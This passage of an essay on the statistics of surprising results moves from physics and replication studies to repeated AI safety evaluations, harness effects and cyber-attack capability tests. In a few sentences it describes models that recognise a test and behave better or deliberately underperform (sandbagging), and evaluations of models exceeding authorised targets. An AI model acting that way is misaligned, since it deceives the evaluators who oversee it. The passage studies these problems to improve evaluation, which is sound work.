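|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 4.2 sigma |
| 2025 | 116,592,072 ± 15 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 0.6 sigma |

The measured value hardly moved, but the calculated value rose by 223 units, about five times its stated uncertainty in 2021. The Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, an international group of theorists, does the calculation. The hardest part is the effect of quarks, which the group originally estimated from experiments that collide electrons with positrons. A newer experiment of this kind disagreed with the older ones, so for the 2025 value the group relied on lattice calculations, which simulate the quarks on supercomputers. Theorists have not yet explained why the collision experiments disagree.

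The measurement was apparently right, and the surprise came from an expected value whose uncertainty was too small. Repeating the measurement could not have exposed this problem. Fermilab did repeat it, with much more data, and by 2023 the difference from the old calculation had grown to about five sigma. Similarly, rerunning a test would not show a developer that a forecast of 0.30 came from a poor choice of earlier models.

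### A measurement from a closed collider

In 2022, the CDF Collaboration published *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CDF II detector*. Its value for the mass of the W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak force, was about seven sigma above the Standard Model's prediction. The data came from the Tevatron, a Fermilab collider that closed in 2011, so the collaboration could reanalyse its data but not collect more.

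Other experiments could still measure the same quantity, because a W boson has the same mass wherever a collider produces it:

| Source | W boson mass, in MeV |
|---|---|
| Standard Model, as CDF gave it | 80,357 ± 6 |
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
| ATLAS, 2024 | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
| CMS, 2024 | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |

CMS's measurement of the W boson's mass is almost as precise as CDF's and agrees with the Standard Model. If their errors are independent, the two values are more than five sigma apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A working group from the Tevatron and the Large Hadron Collider had already found in 2023 that CDF's value disagreed with the other measurements, and recommended an average that left it out. The evidence is now clearly against CDF's value, though nobody had identified an error in CDF's analysis when CMS announced its result.

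### Why physicists ask for five sigma

Particle physicists usually don't claim a discovery below five sigma, a level that chance alone would reach about once in 3.5 million experiments if there were nothing new to find. ATLAS and CMS reached this level in July 2012, when they announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson.

A few days later, the statistician Tony O'Hagan asked the members of a Bayesian society, on Lindley's behalf, why physicists required such extreme evidence. O'Hagan thought the requirement made sense only if the Higgs boson had been very improbable beforehand or a false announcement would have terrible consequences, and he believed neither was true. In the message, which Sprenger quotes, he asked whether anyone had told the physicists "what bad science that is".

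Mayo, in *Experimental Flukes and Statistical Modeling in the Higgs Discovery*, partly answers him with the physicist Robert Cousins's explanation that five sigma began mainly as a crude allowance for searching in many places. If a search multiplies the chance of a false alarm by 370, as at 750 GeV, a local significance of five sigma still leaves only about a 1 in 9,400 chance of one. Physicists now often calculate the global significance as well, so this reason for requiring five sigma is somewhat weaker than it was.

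Physicists have seen many bumps in their data disappear. Guido Tonelli, a spokesman for CMS, said that most of their discoveries were false. Mayo describes their working rule as roughly to collect more data at two sigma and infer a discovery at five, though physicists never meant it to be strict. The evidence for the Higgs went beyond passing five sigma, because two separate detectors had found the particle and the signal grew to seven sigma with more data.

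O'Hagan's two conditions also leave out the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which gives Bayesians a reason to want a stricter threshold in large samples. With ten million observations and the same unit-information prior as before, a three-sigma result favours the test hypothesis by about 35 to 1, while a five-sigma result counts against it by about 85 to 1. These figures depend on the prior, but they show that a Bayesian could want more than three sigma without thinking the discovery improbable or a mistake disastrous.

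O'Hagan later said he had meant to be provocative, but he still preferred a Bayesian analysis. He suggested that physicists would surely announce the Higgs boson if they were 99.99% certain it existed. Mayo replied that many physicists already believed in it before they built the collider, and that believing in a particle is different from having evidence of its discovery. This is a good objection to using the posterior probability alone, but a Bayesian can also require a large Bayes factor, which measures what the new data contributed.

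No number of sigma protects against the problems behind the other three cases. OPERA's result had six sigma, CDF's about seven, and the muon measurement about five by 2023. Physicists were right that chance was an unlikely explanation for all three, but that did not mean they had found new physics. The 750 GeV bump, which probably was chance, never came close to five sigma.

### How often results hold up when researchers repeat them

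Four famous cases from physics can't show how often surprising results are wrong, because people remember the most dramatic ones. Psychologists have tried to find out by repeating many studies. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), by the Open Science Collaboration, reported replications of 100 studies from three journals. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The average effect was about half as large in the replications.

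The other 64% of the original findings were not necessarily false, since a study of a real effect can also fail to reach significance. In *A comment on replication, P-values and evidence* (1992), Steven Goodman, a physician and statistician, explained how often this should happen. Suppose a study has a two-sided p-value of exactly 0.05, and the true effect equals the observed one. An identical second study is equally likely to produce an estimate above or below that effect. Since the observed effect is exactly on the boundary of significance, the second study has only a 50% chance of being significant.

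The same calculation for other p-values moves the observed effect farther from the boundary:

| First p-value | Distance from zero, in standard errors | Chance that a repeat reaches 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 73% |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 91% |

Goodman calculated that a result at the 5% level has a 50% chance of repeating, much lower than the roughly 95% that many people expect. The chance is even lower if the first study exaggerated the effect.

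His calculation can't by itself explain the psychologists' 36%. They chose sample sizes that gave their replications an average power of about 92% to detect the effects originally reported. If those effects had been accurate, nearly nine in ten replications should have reached significance. Many of the true effects must therefore have been smaller than the first studies reported, or have changed with the people and the setting. Published effects are likely to be exaggerated when journals prefer significant results, because a small study of a modest effect usually reaches significance only if chance makes the effect look larger.

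In *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016), the statisticians Prasad Patil, Roger Peng and Jeffrey Leek asked whether the replications fell outside the range that the original studies predicted. For each original study they calculated a 95% prediction interval for the second result, allowing for chance error in both. For correlations, which range from −1 to 1, the interval on a suitably transformed scale is

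original result ± 1.96 × √[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of participants in the two studies. Patil and colleagues found that 77% of the replications were inside their intervals.

This is a much better record than 36%, but the intervals were often very wide. If an original study with 50 participants found a correlation of 0.40, the interval for a replication of the same size runs from about 0.02 to 0.68. A second result close to zero would count as consistent with the first but give little reason to believe in the effect. The 77% is also still well short of 95%. Prediction intervals allow for chance error but not for a first result that someone published because it was large.

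### How far to shrink a single result

Medicine has enough trials on record to estimate how much a typical result exaggerates the true effect. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2021), Erik van Zwet, Simon Schwab and Stephen Senn used the results of 23,551 clinical trials from the Cochrane database, a collection of medical reviews. They divided each trial's estimated effect by its standard error. This ratio equals the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus a chance error with a standard deviation of one. Because they knew the spread of the chance errors, they could work out from the observed ratios how widely the true effects vary.

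The true effects were mostly small compared with the chance errors. Half the trials had a power of 13% or less to detect the effect they were studying. Van Zwet and colleagues estimated that a result just significant at the 5% level exaggerates the true effect by a factor of 1.7 on average. They recommend shrinking the estimate towards zero to correct for this. In the simplest version, if true effects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and the estimate has a standard error s, the best guess is

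estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²)

A precise trial has a small standard error (s), so its estimate hardly shrinks. The estimate from a noisy trial shrinks a great deal if effects in that field are usually small. Van Zwet and colleagues combined several distributions to fit the data better.

In *How large should the next study be?*, van Zwet and Goodman (2022) estimated that an identical repeat of a trial with a p-value of 0.05 has less than a 30% chance of being significant, compared with 50% in Goodman's earlier calculation. However, the original trial has about a 93% chance of having found the right direction of the effect. A single significant trial is therefore usually right about whether a treatment helps or harms, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

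### What this record means for the different views

These findings support Fisher's advice to treat a single significant result as a reason to investigate. But his standard for demonstrating a phenomenon, an experiment that rarely fails to give a significant result, is not sufficient, because OPERA's experiment met it while the cable was loose. Neyman and Pearson's error rates are similarly limited, because they hold only if the test's assumptions are true.

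Error statisticians can claim the strongest support from the physics cases. The OPERA team found the fault by testing separate parts of the experiment, and ATLAS's global significance is an error probability that accounts for the search. The CDF case is harder for them, since nobody found the flaw by examining the measurement itself and the best evidence came from other experiments.

Bayesians can use the clinical trials to answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary, because van Zwet and colleagues estimated theirs from past results. The OPERA case also supports Bayesians, since earlier evidence about the speed of neutrinos was a good reason to doubt the new result. But as in the telepathy experiment, a Bayesian who ignored possible faults in the experiment could have ended up favouring faster-than-light neutrinos. The muon case matters most to those who treat the range as a forecast,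 because the forecasters had underestimated their uncertainty.

None of the rates above applies directly to a test of an AI model. The psychology studies were published in journals that favour significant results, whereas a developer who plans one test and reports it whatever the score avoids that selection. Clinical trials compare treatments whose effects are often small, but a new AI model may differ greatly from its predecessors. A forecast based on earlier models may therefore be far off, and large real departures could be more common than in medicine. Shrinkage corrects only for chance error, so it would not remove the effect of leaked answers.

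A developer could instead estimate the right amount of shrinkage from earlier forecasts of AI test scores. Suppose models' true success rates have typically differed from these forecasts by 10 percentage points. On a 50-task test, the standard error at a success rate of 0.30 is about 6.5 points. The formula shrinks the developer's excess of 16 points to about 11, for an estimated success rate of 0.41. If true rates typically differ from forecasts by only 3 points, the excess shrinks to about 3 points, and the estimate is 0.33. The policy's limit of 0.40 lies between these two estimates.

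## What can and cannot be repeated in a safety evaluation of one AI model

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, or whether it behaves in ways its developer has tried to prevent. In one evaluation, OpenAI gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target the testers authorised.

Suppose that the 50 tasks in the example are steps in a cyberattack. A score of 23 instead of 15 would then worry people, and many of them would ask the developer to run the test again. But a second run could mean several things, depending on what the developer changes:

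| What changes in the repeat | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Only the random sampling of answers | Would this model score about 23 again on these 50 tasks? |
| The tasks | Is the model as good at other tasks of this kind? |
| The elicitation: prompts, tools and computing budget | How much of the score depends on how the testers used the model? |
| The training run | Does this training method reliably produce models this capable? |
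| The model itself | Do other new models also beat forecasts made in this way? |

A language model samples its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Training the model again from a different random start would produce a slightly different model. Testing that model would be useful to a company that plans to reuse the training method, but it would provide little information about the model the company is about to release. Testing some other new model mainly checks the forecasting method. If that model also does much better than forecast, the method probably underestimates new models in general.

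The developer's policy concerns the success rate on tasks of the kind tested, so repeating the test with new tasks would be most useful, although reusing the old tasks is easiest.

### How much repeated running helps

The 23 could be lucky in two ways. The model may have had good luck with its answers, or the 50 tasks may happen to suit it. If a test has n tasks and the model attempts each of them K times, the variance of its average score is

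(between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / n

The between-task variance measures how much the model's probability of success differs from task to task. The within-task variance measures how much its results differ between attempts at the same task. Statisticians have long split variance this way, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the method to language models when most researchers reported scores without a margin of error.

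At a success rate of 0.30, single results have a total variance of 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21. Suppose that 0.15 of this is between tasks and 0.06 within them. Taking the square root of the formula gives the standard error:

| Attempts at each task | Standard error, for tasks of this kind | Standard error, for these 50 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.015 |
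| 10 | 0.056 | 0.011 |
| no limit | 0.055 | 0 |

Ten runs cost ten times as much as one but reduce the standard error in the middle column only from 0.065 to 0.056. More runs cannot bring it below 0.055, because the developer would still have only 50 tasks.

How much repetition helps depends on the test. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of solving the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and unlimited repetition would remove two thirds of the variance. Repetition can help much less on real tests. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the one that gained most. The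 models ran at a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, so repetition may help more at higher temperatures.

Some repetition is still worthwhile when new tasks are expensive. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of attempts per task as

√[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of an attempt)]

If a new task costs a hundred times as much as one more attempt, this comes to √(0.4 × 100), or about six attempts in the 50-task example.

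Running the same tasks again is also a poor way to find out whether the 23 was luck. Suppose that the forecast of 0.30 was right. The tasks that the model solved are mostly ones that suit it, and with the variances above it would solve each of them again with an average probability of 0.80. For the tasks it failed, the average is 0.086. The expected second score is

23 × 0.80 + 27 × 0.086 = 20.7

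If the model's true success rate is 0.46, its expected score on a second run of the same tasks is about 23. The developer could hardly distinguish this rate from 0.30 with one more run, because the second score would typically vary by nearly two tasks. On 50 new tasks, the expected scores would be 15 for a rate of 0.30 and 23 for a rate of 0.46, which are much easier to tell apart.

### When only these tasks matter

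Sometimes nobody cares about other tasks. The 50 tasks might be a complete list of the actions that a policy forbids. The choice of tasks is then no longer a source of chance, since every repetition would use the same ones. The between-task variance drops out of the formula, which leaves

within-task variance / (n × K)

These are the figures in the last column of the table, and here repetition helps a great deal.

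*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Suppose ten runs on the 50 tasks gave an average of 0.46. Both variances would be slightly larger, because pass-or-fail results vary more near one half. The 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate would run from about 0.44 to 0.48 on these 50 tasks, but from about 0.34 to 0.58 on tasks of this kind in general. The model would be clearly above the policy's limit of 0.40 on the tasks tested, but its general success rate could still be below the limit.

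Many testers count every attempt as a separate task, which gives the wrong interval both for new problems and for the fixed set. When Zhou and colleagues did this with their own data, the interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

A developer with only one run can still calculate the standard error for tasks in general, because the 50 results contain both kinds of variation. But the developer can't tell from one run how much of the 0.21 lies within tasks, and so can't calculate the interval for these tasks alone. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a usable estimate of the split, and they consider getting that estimate a better reason to repeat the test than the small gain in precision.

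Variation within tasks can itself also matter for safety, because an average score understates the danger if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds at a particular attack one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. *NIST benchmark reliability*, Princeton University's response to a NIST consultation, uses more than 500 test runs of 14 models to argue for measuring reliability as well as accuracy.

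### Tasks that come in families

The formula above treats the tasks as independent draws, which they often aren't. If tasks come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the 50 tasks form ten families of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between tasks in the same family, the variance of the number solved is multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The standard deviation rises from 3.24 to 4.8, and the expected range widens from 9–22 to about 6–24. The probability of scoring 23 or more rises from 0.012 to about 0.06. The stronger clumping considered earlier corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

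Miller found that this correction roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. On another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

The correlation between related tasks varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it at 0.74 for school mathematics problems that share a template, with only the names and numbers changed, and at about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. In the developer's families of five, a correlation of 0.04 would give a p-value of about 0.02, and a correlation of 0.74 would give about 0.12. The same score could therefore look surprising or ordinary, depending on how the tasks were related.

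Ten families are too few to estimate the correlation well from one run. Qiu tried a standard method that resamples whole families from the test data. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Intervals that used a correlation estimated beforehand from other questions contained it 93% to 98% of the time on the clustered tests. For the programming tasks, the results of ten earlier systems were usually enough to predict how much clustering would widen the spread for a typical new system.

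A developer who can't repeat a test can estimate the correlation from earlier models' results on the same families. The estimate may be wrong for the new model, since Qiu found that the correlation varied considerably between systems.

### Methods for small evaluations

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many results approximately follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated evaluations and found it too narrow when there were few tasks. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time.

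The choice of method hardly matters for a result of 23 out of 50. The usual interval is 0.32 to 0.60, and the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with a simple Bayesian one, is 0.33 to 0.60. The choice matters a great deal when a model never does the dangerous thing in the test, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester were certain that the model never would. The Wilson interval still extends up to 7% after 0 out of 50, and up to 0.4% after 0 out of 1,000. Readers who learn that a model misbehaved in 0% of cases therefore need to know how many cases there were.

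The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, fits one Bayesian model to results at several levels at once, such as attempts, tasks, subject areas and AI models. Each group's estimate moves partway towards the others, much as the clinical-trial researchers shrank their results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *HiBayES* and recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

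They also criticise comparing a single number with a safety limit. If the limit is 25% correct answers, few people would consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous. A Bayesian model instead gives the probability that the true rate is above the limit. But it can only estimate variation that appears in its data or its priors. If the developer used one set of prompts, the results contain no information about how the AI model would do with different ones.

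The developer can gain some precision by comparing the new model with an earlier one task by task. Suppose that the earlier model solved 15 of the same 50 tasks. Comparing the two totals gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.05. But suppose also that the models differed on only 12 tasks, of which the new model alone solved ten and the earlier model alone solved two. If they were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded, and a split at least this favourable to the new model would have a probability of

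(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.019

Miller recommends comparing models on the same tasks because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Such a comparison shows whether one model beats another on these tasks, but it does not establish whether the forecast was right.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that does these calculations and corrects for multiple comparisons. To demonstrate it, Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only the totals were public, so Chandrahas could not compare the models question by question, which might have separated more of them.

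Frequentists and Bayesians disagree in this field, as they do elsewhere. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces another software package for small evaluations. Its developers chose frequentist methods, although they agree that Bayesian methods have advantages in small samples and give the kind of probability that people wrongly think confidence intervals give.

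None of these methods can correct for a difference in how the testers used the model. Chandrahas warns that the software takes each score as given, even if it is comparing scores from different test conditions.

### One model, two test set-ups

The largest differences between runs can come from elicitation, which is how the model is set up to do the task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its organisers have published unusually clear figures on the effect of the set-up, though it isn't a safety evaluation.

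They connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the games through two different harnesses, a harness being the program that passes information between a model and a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing memory. It preserves the model's earlier reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

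| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores differ by 37 percentage points, which is far more than chance in the choice of games could explain. According to *Schema* (2026), the organisers' test set has 55 games and the overall score is the average over games. Each game's score lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of an average of 0.627 can be at most

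√(0.627 × 0.373 / 55) = 0.065

The gap is more than five times as large. Running the Standard harness a hundred times would have given a very precise average, but it would not have shown that the same model could score 99.9%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on the two memory features. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the explanation is plausible, and the organisers' later results with Astra fit it.

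The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings available to every customer. He ruled out harnesses built specially for the test and wanted companies to state their settings and costs clearly. Without that information, readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

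Of the two Astra scores, the one from the Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. But a safety evaluation is usually meant to find out what people could do with the model, so it should give the model at least the features that users will have. Even then, someone may later find a better way to use it. A high score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a low one may only mean that the testers didn't get the model to do all it can.

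A forecast therefore has to specify the test set-up as well as how to count cheating, which made a large difference to METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a change to a test's description or to the available tools as creating a different test environment, even if the task is the same. If the developer based the 0.30 on earlier models without memory features and then tested the new model with them, a score of 23 could be surprising because of the features rather than the model.

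### Obstacles to a true repeat

New tasks would be the best check on the developer's 23, but good ones take a lot of money or expert work to produce. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost about $2 million, and a mathematics test of about 300 problems that needed more than 60 mathematicians. Running a test can also be expensive. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on the run in which Astra scored 62.7%, so ten runs with the same settings would cost about $260,000.

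Testers can also use up tasks by publishing them, because the tasks can end up in training text. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) used the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games to test two OpenAI models released after the games, and could not rule out that the models had been trained on them. Keeping tasks secret reduces this risk but does not remove it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges a small risk of leaks even for its "semi-private" games, because testers have to send them to models that run on other companies' computers.

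The secret games are also deliberately harder than the public ones, so a score on them isn't a straightforward repeat of a public score. The developer's new tasks would have to be as difficult as the original 50. Otherwise a second score of 15 might only mean that the new tasks were harder.

In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. It could supply fresh tasks that someone outside the company controls. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the programme's collection of tests as still growing, so it may not yet include the kind of task a particular developer needs.

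Evaluations that involve people are harder still to repeat. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it, with and without the model's help. People who have learned the task are no longer beginners, so a second trial needs new participants. Measuring how people play the ARC-AGI-3 games is much simpler, but it still took about 500 participants. ARC Prize paid them $115 each for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed. A trial in which people work for days or weeks would cost far more per person.

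If outside testers have access to a model only for a short time before release, they may finish one run and have no time to investigate a strange result. The company may then withdraw the model. It may also change the model or add safeguards, so a second score may come from a different system. Zhou and colleagues warn that models reached through a company's servers can change or disappear, and that their own checks could not have detected gradual changes during the two weeks they spent collecting data.

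Poor records can prevent a repeat even when the model is still available. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from early 2026, describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". To repeat the test, another team would need the exact model version, prompts, tools, compute limits and scoring rules. Without them, the team couldn't tell whether a different score came from chance or from a different set-up.

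A model may also recognise the test. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* removed the benchmark's name and the games' real labels, but a model could still have recognised a game by how it looked or behaved, which might have helped it solve the puzzle. In a safety evaluation, a model that recognises the test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly at dangerous tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. Running the same test a hundred times would not solve this problem if every run contained the same clues, because the testers would only get a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it recognises the test.

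## Unexpected safety evaluation results of 2025 and 2026, read both ways

Safety testers have published several surprising results since 2025, on simulated cyberattacks, long software tasks and laboratory biology. Each depends on a small number of attempts, tasks or successes. The author calculated the p-values, severities and Bayesian probabilities below from the published figures, except where the text credits a source.

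### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

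Ten attempts say little about how often a model succeeds. The exact 95% confidence interval for the completion rate runs from 7% to 65% for the first version and from 26% to 88% for the second. To compare them, suppose that both versions were equally good and that chance decided which nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine attempts from 20, and the newer version has six or more of the completions with probability

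(25,200 + 5,400 + 450 + 10) / 167,960 = 0.18

An error statistician would call this poor evidence of improvement. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over each version's completion rate gets a 90% probability that the newer version is better, but this calculation gives no probability to the two rates being equal. If the Bayesian instead compares one shared rate with two unrelated rates, the Bayes factor in favour of a difference is only 1.2. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack that the first version had not, which is better evidence of improvement.

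The two approaches can also assess claims about each version separately. This table gives the severity with which the attempts tested each claim, and the claim's posterior probability from the same even spread:

| Claim about the completion rate | Severity, 3 of 10 | Probability, 3 of 10 | Severity, 6 of 10 | Probability, 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.98 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
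| above 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| above 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

It is much easier to tell whether Mythos Preview can finish the attack at all. A single genuine completion proves that it can, whatever prior or significance level someone prefers, because even one completion would be impossible if the completion rate were zero. Even at a rate of 7%, the bottom of the first interval, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

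The three completions are more or less surprising depending on which models Mythos Preview is compared with. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, had ten attempts with the same budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and never finished. If the two models were equally good, the probability that all three completions would come from Mythos Preview is 0.11. AISI had made 40 attempts with that budget across six earlier models, none of which finished, and including all 40 in the comparison lowers the probability to 0.006. But some of those models were weaker than Opus 4.6, so the lower probability shows only that Mythos Preview is better than the group as a whole.

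AISI also reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The three full completions account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in ten attempts, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6. Treating the steps as 320 independent tasks would give a far too narrow interval. If each step had an independent 22 in 32 chance of success, a model would complete all 32 in only about six of every million attempts, but Mythos Preview did so in three of ten.

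All ten attempts were on the same network, so they can't show how Mythos Preview would do on others. AISI notes that its networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

### Two models above a trend line

AISI also uses a separate set of cyber tasks to track how long a task the best models can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI measured for over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate for the rest. From a model's successes and failures, AISI calculates an 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, this was 16 minutes.

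AISI fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then came out well above both curves.

AISI gives no number in its text for either model's horizon, but a rough calculation shows how large the excess could be. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the curve, a doubling time of 4.7 months predicts a horizon of about 40 minutes by April 2026 and eight hours about 23 months after Sonnet 4.5. But Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. If those six are typical of such long tasks, the two models were well over a year ahead of the trend.

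Six tasks are enough to cast serious doubt on the old curve but not to say where the horizon now is. A model that solved half of all such long tasks would solve all six about 1.6% of the time. One that solved 80% would do so 26% of the time. The claim that Mythos Preview solves more than half of them therefore has a severity of 0.98, but the claim that it solves more than 80% has a severity of only 0.74. (These figures count each task once, however many attempts the model made at it.)

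The set of tasks also makes it hard to measure better performance, because the longest one takes an expert only 12 hours. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget in its simulated networks, to compare models over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI left out each model in turn to check whether its doubling time depended on any one of them, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Those figures would put the April 2026 horizon between about 38 and 46 minutes. It would be a mistake to use this as an expected range for the next model, because it allows for some uncertainty about the slope but none for how far individual models lie from the curve. AISI describes the curve as neither a prediction nor a law. An expected range would have to include the scatter around the curve, which would be hard to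 estimate from so few models.

AISI said it was "too early to tell" whether the jump marked a new trend, and the Bayesian reading shows why. Suppose progress has either become permanently faster or jumped once and will now continue at the old rate. Either way, two models released in the spring of 2026 would be expected to score far above the old curve. The Bayes factor between the two hypotheses is therefore close to 1, and someone who thought them equally likely beforehand should still think so. The two results are also weaker evidence than two independent surprises would be, because AISI gave both models the same tasks under the same limits.

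Results from later models should show which hypothesis is right. Over the next six months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.4 if there was a single jump and growth then continued at the old rate, or by a factor of 5.3 if the horizon now doubles every two and a half months. But AISI would need longer tasks to see the difference, since the current ones are already too easy.

### A score at the top of the scale

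METR had the same difficulty with software tasks. On 8 May 2026, it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On METR's main measure, the time horizon at a 50% success rate, the estimate was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

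P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. To locate h, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including long ones that the model often fails. METR (2026) had recently doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, but there were still only 31 of them among 228. As The Decoder reports, only five take 16 hours or more, and METR called measurements in that range "unstable and less meaningful".

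Five tasks are too few to distinguish between very different horizons. With b equal to 1, a model would solve a 16-hour task with a probability of 0.35 if its horizon were 8.5 hours, and 0.77 if it were 55 hours. On average, it would solve about two of five such tasks with the shorter horizon and about four with the longer one. Chance alone makes the number solved vary by about one.

METR runs each task six times, so five tasks give 30 results, but these are less informative than 30 independent results. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If long tasks show the same pattern and the mixed ones succeed half the time, the standard error of the average over five tasks is 19 percentage points, compared with 9 if the 30 runs were independent.

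METR's interval extends well below 16 hours, so "at least 16 hours" does not mean that the true horizon almost certainly exceeds 16 hours. If this is a 95% interval and the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the claim "above 16 hours" has a severity of only about 0.74. An error statistician could say that the tests give good evidence for a horizon above eight hours, some evidence for one above 16, and very little evidence about whether it is 20 or 50.

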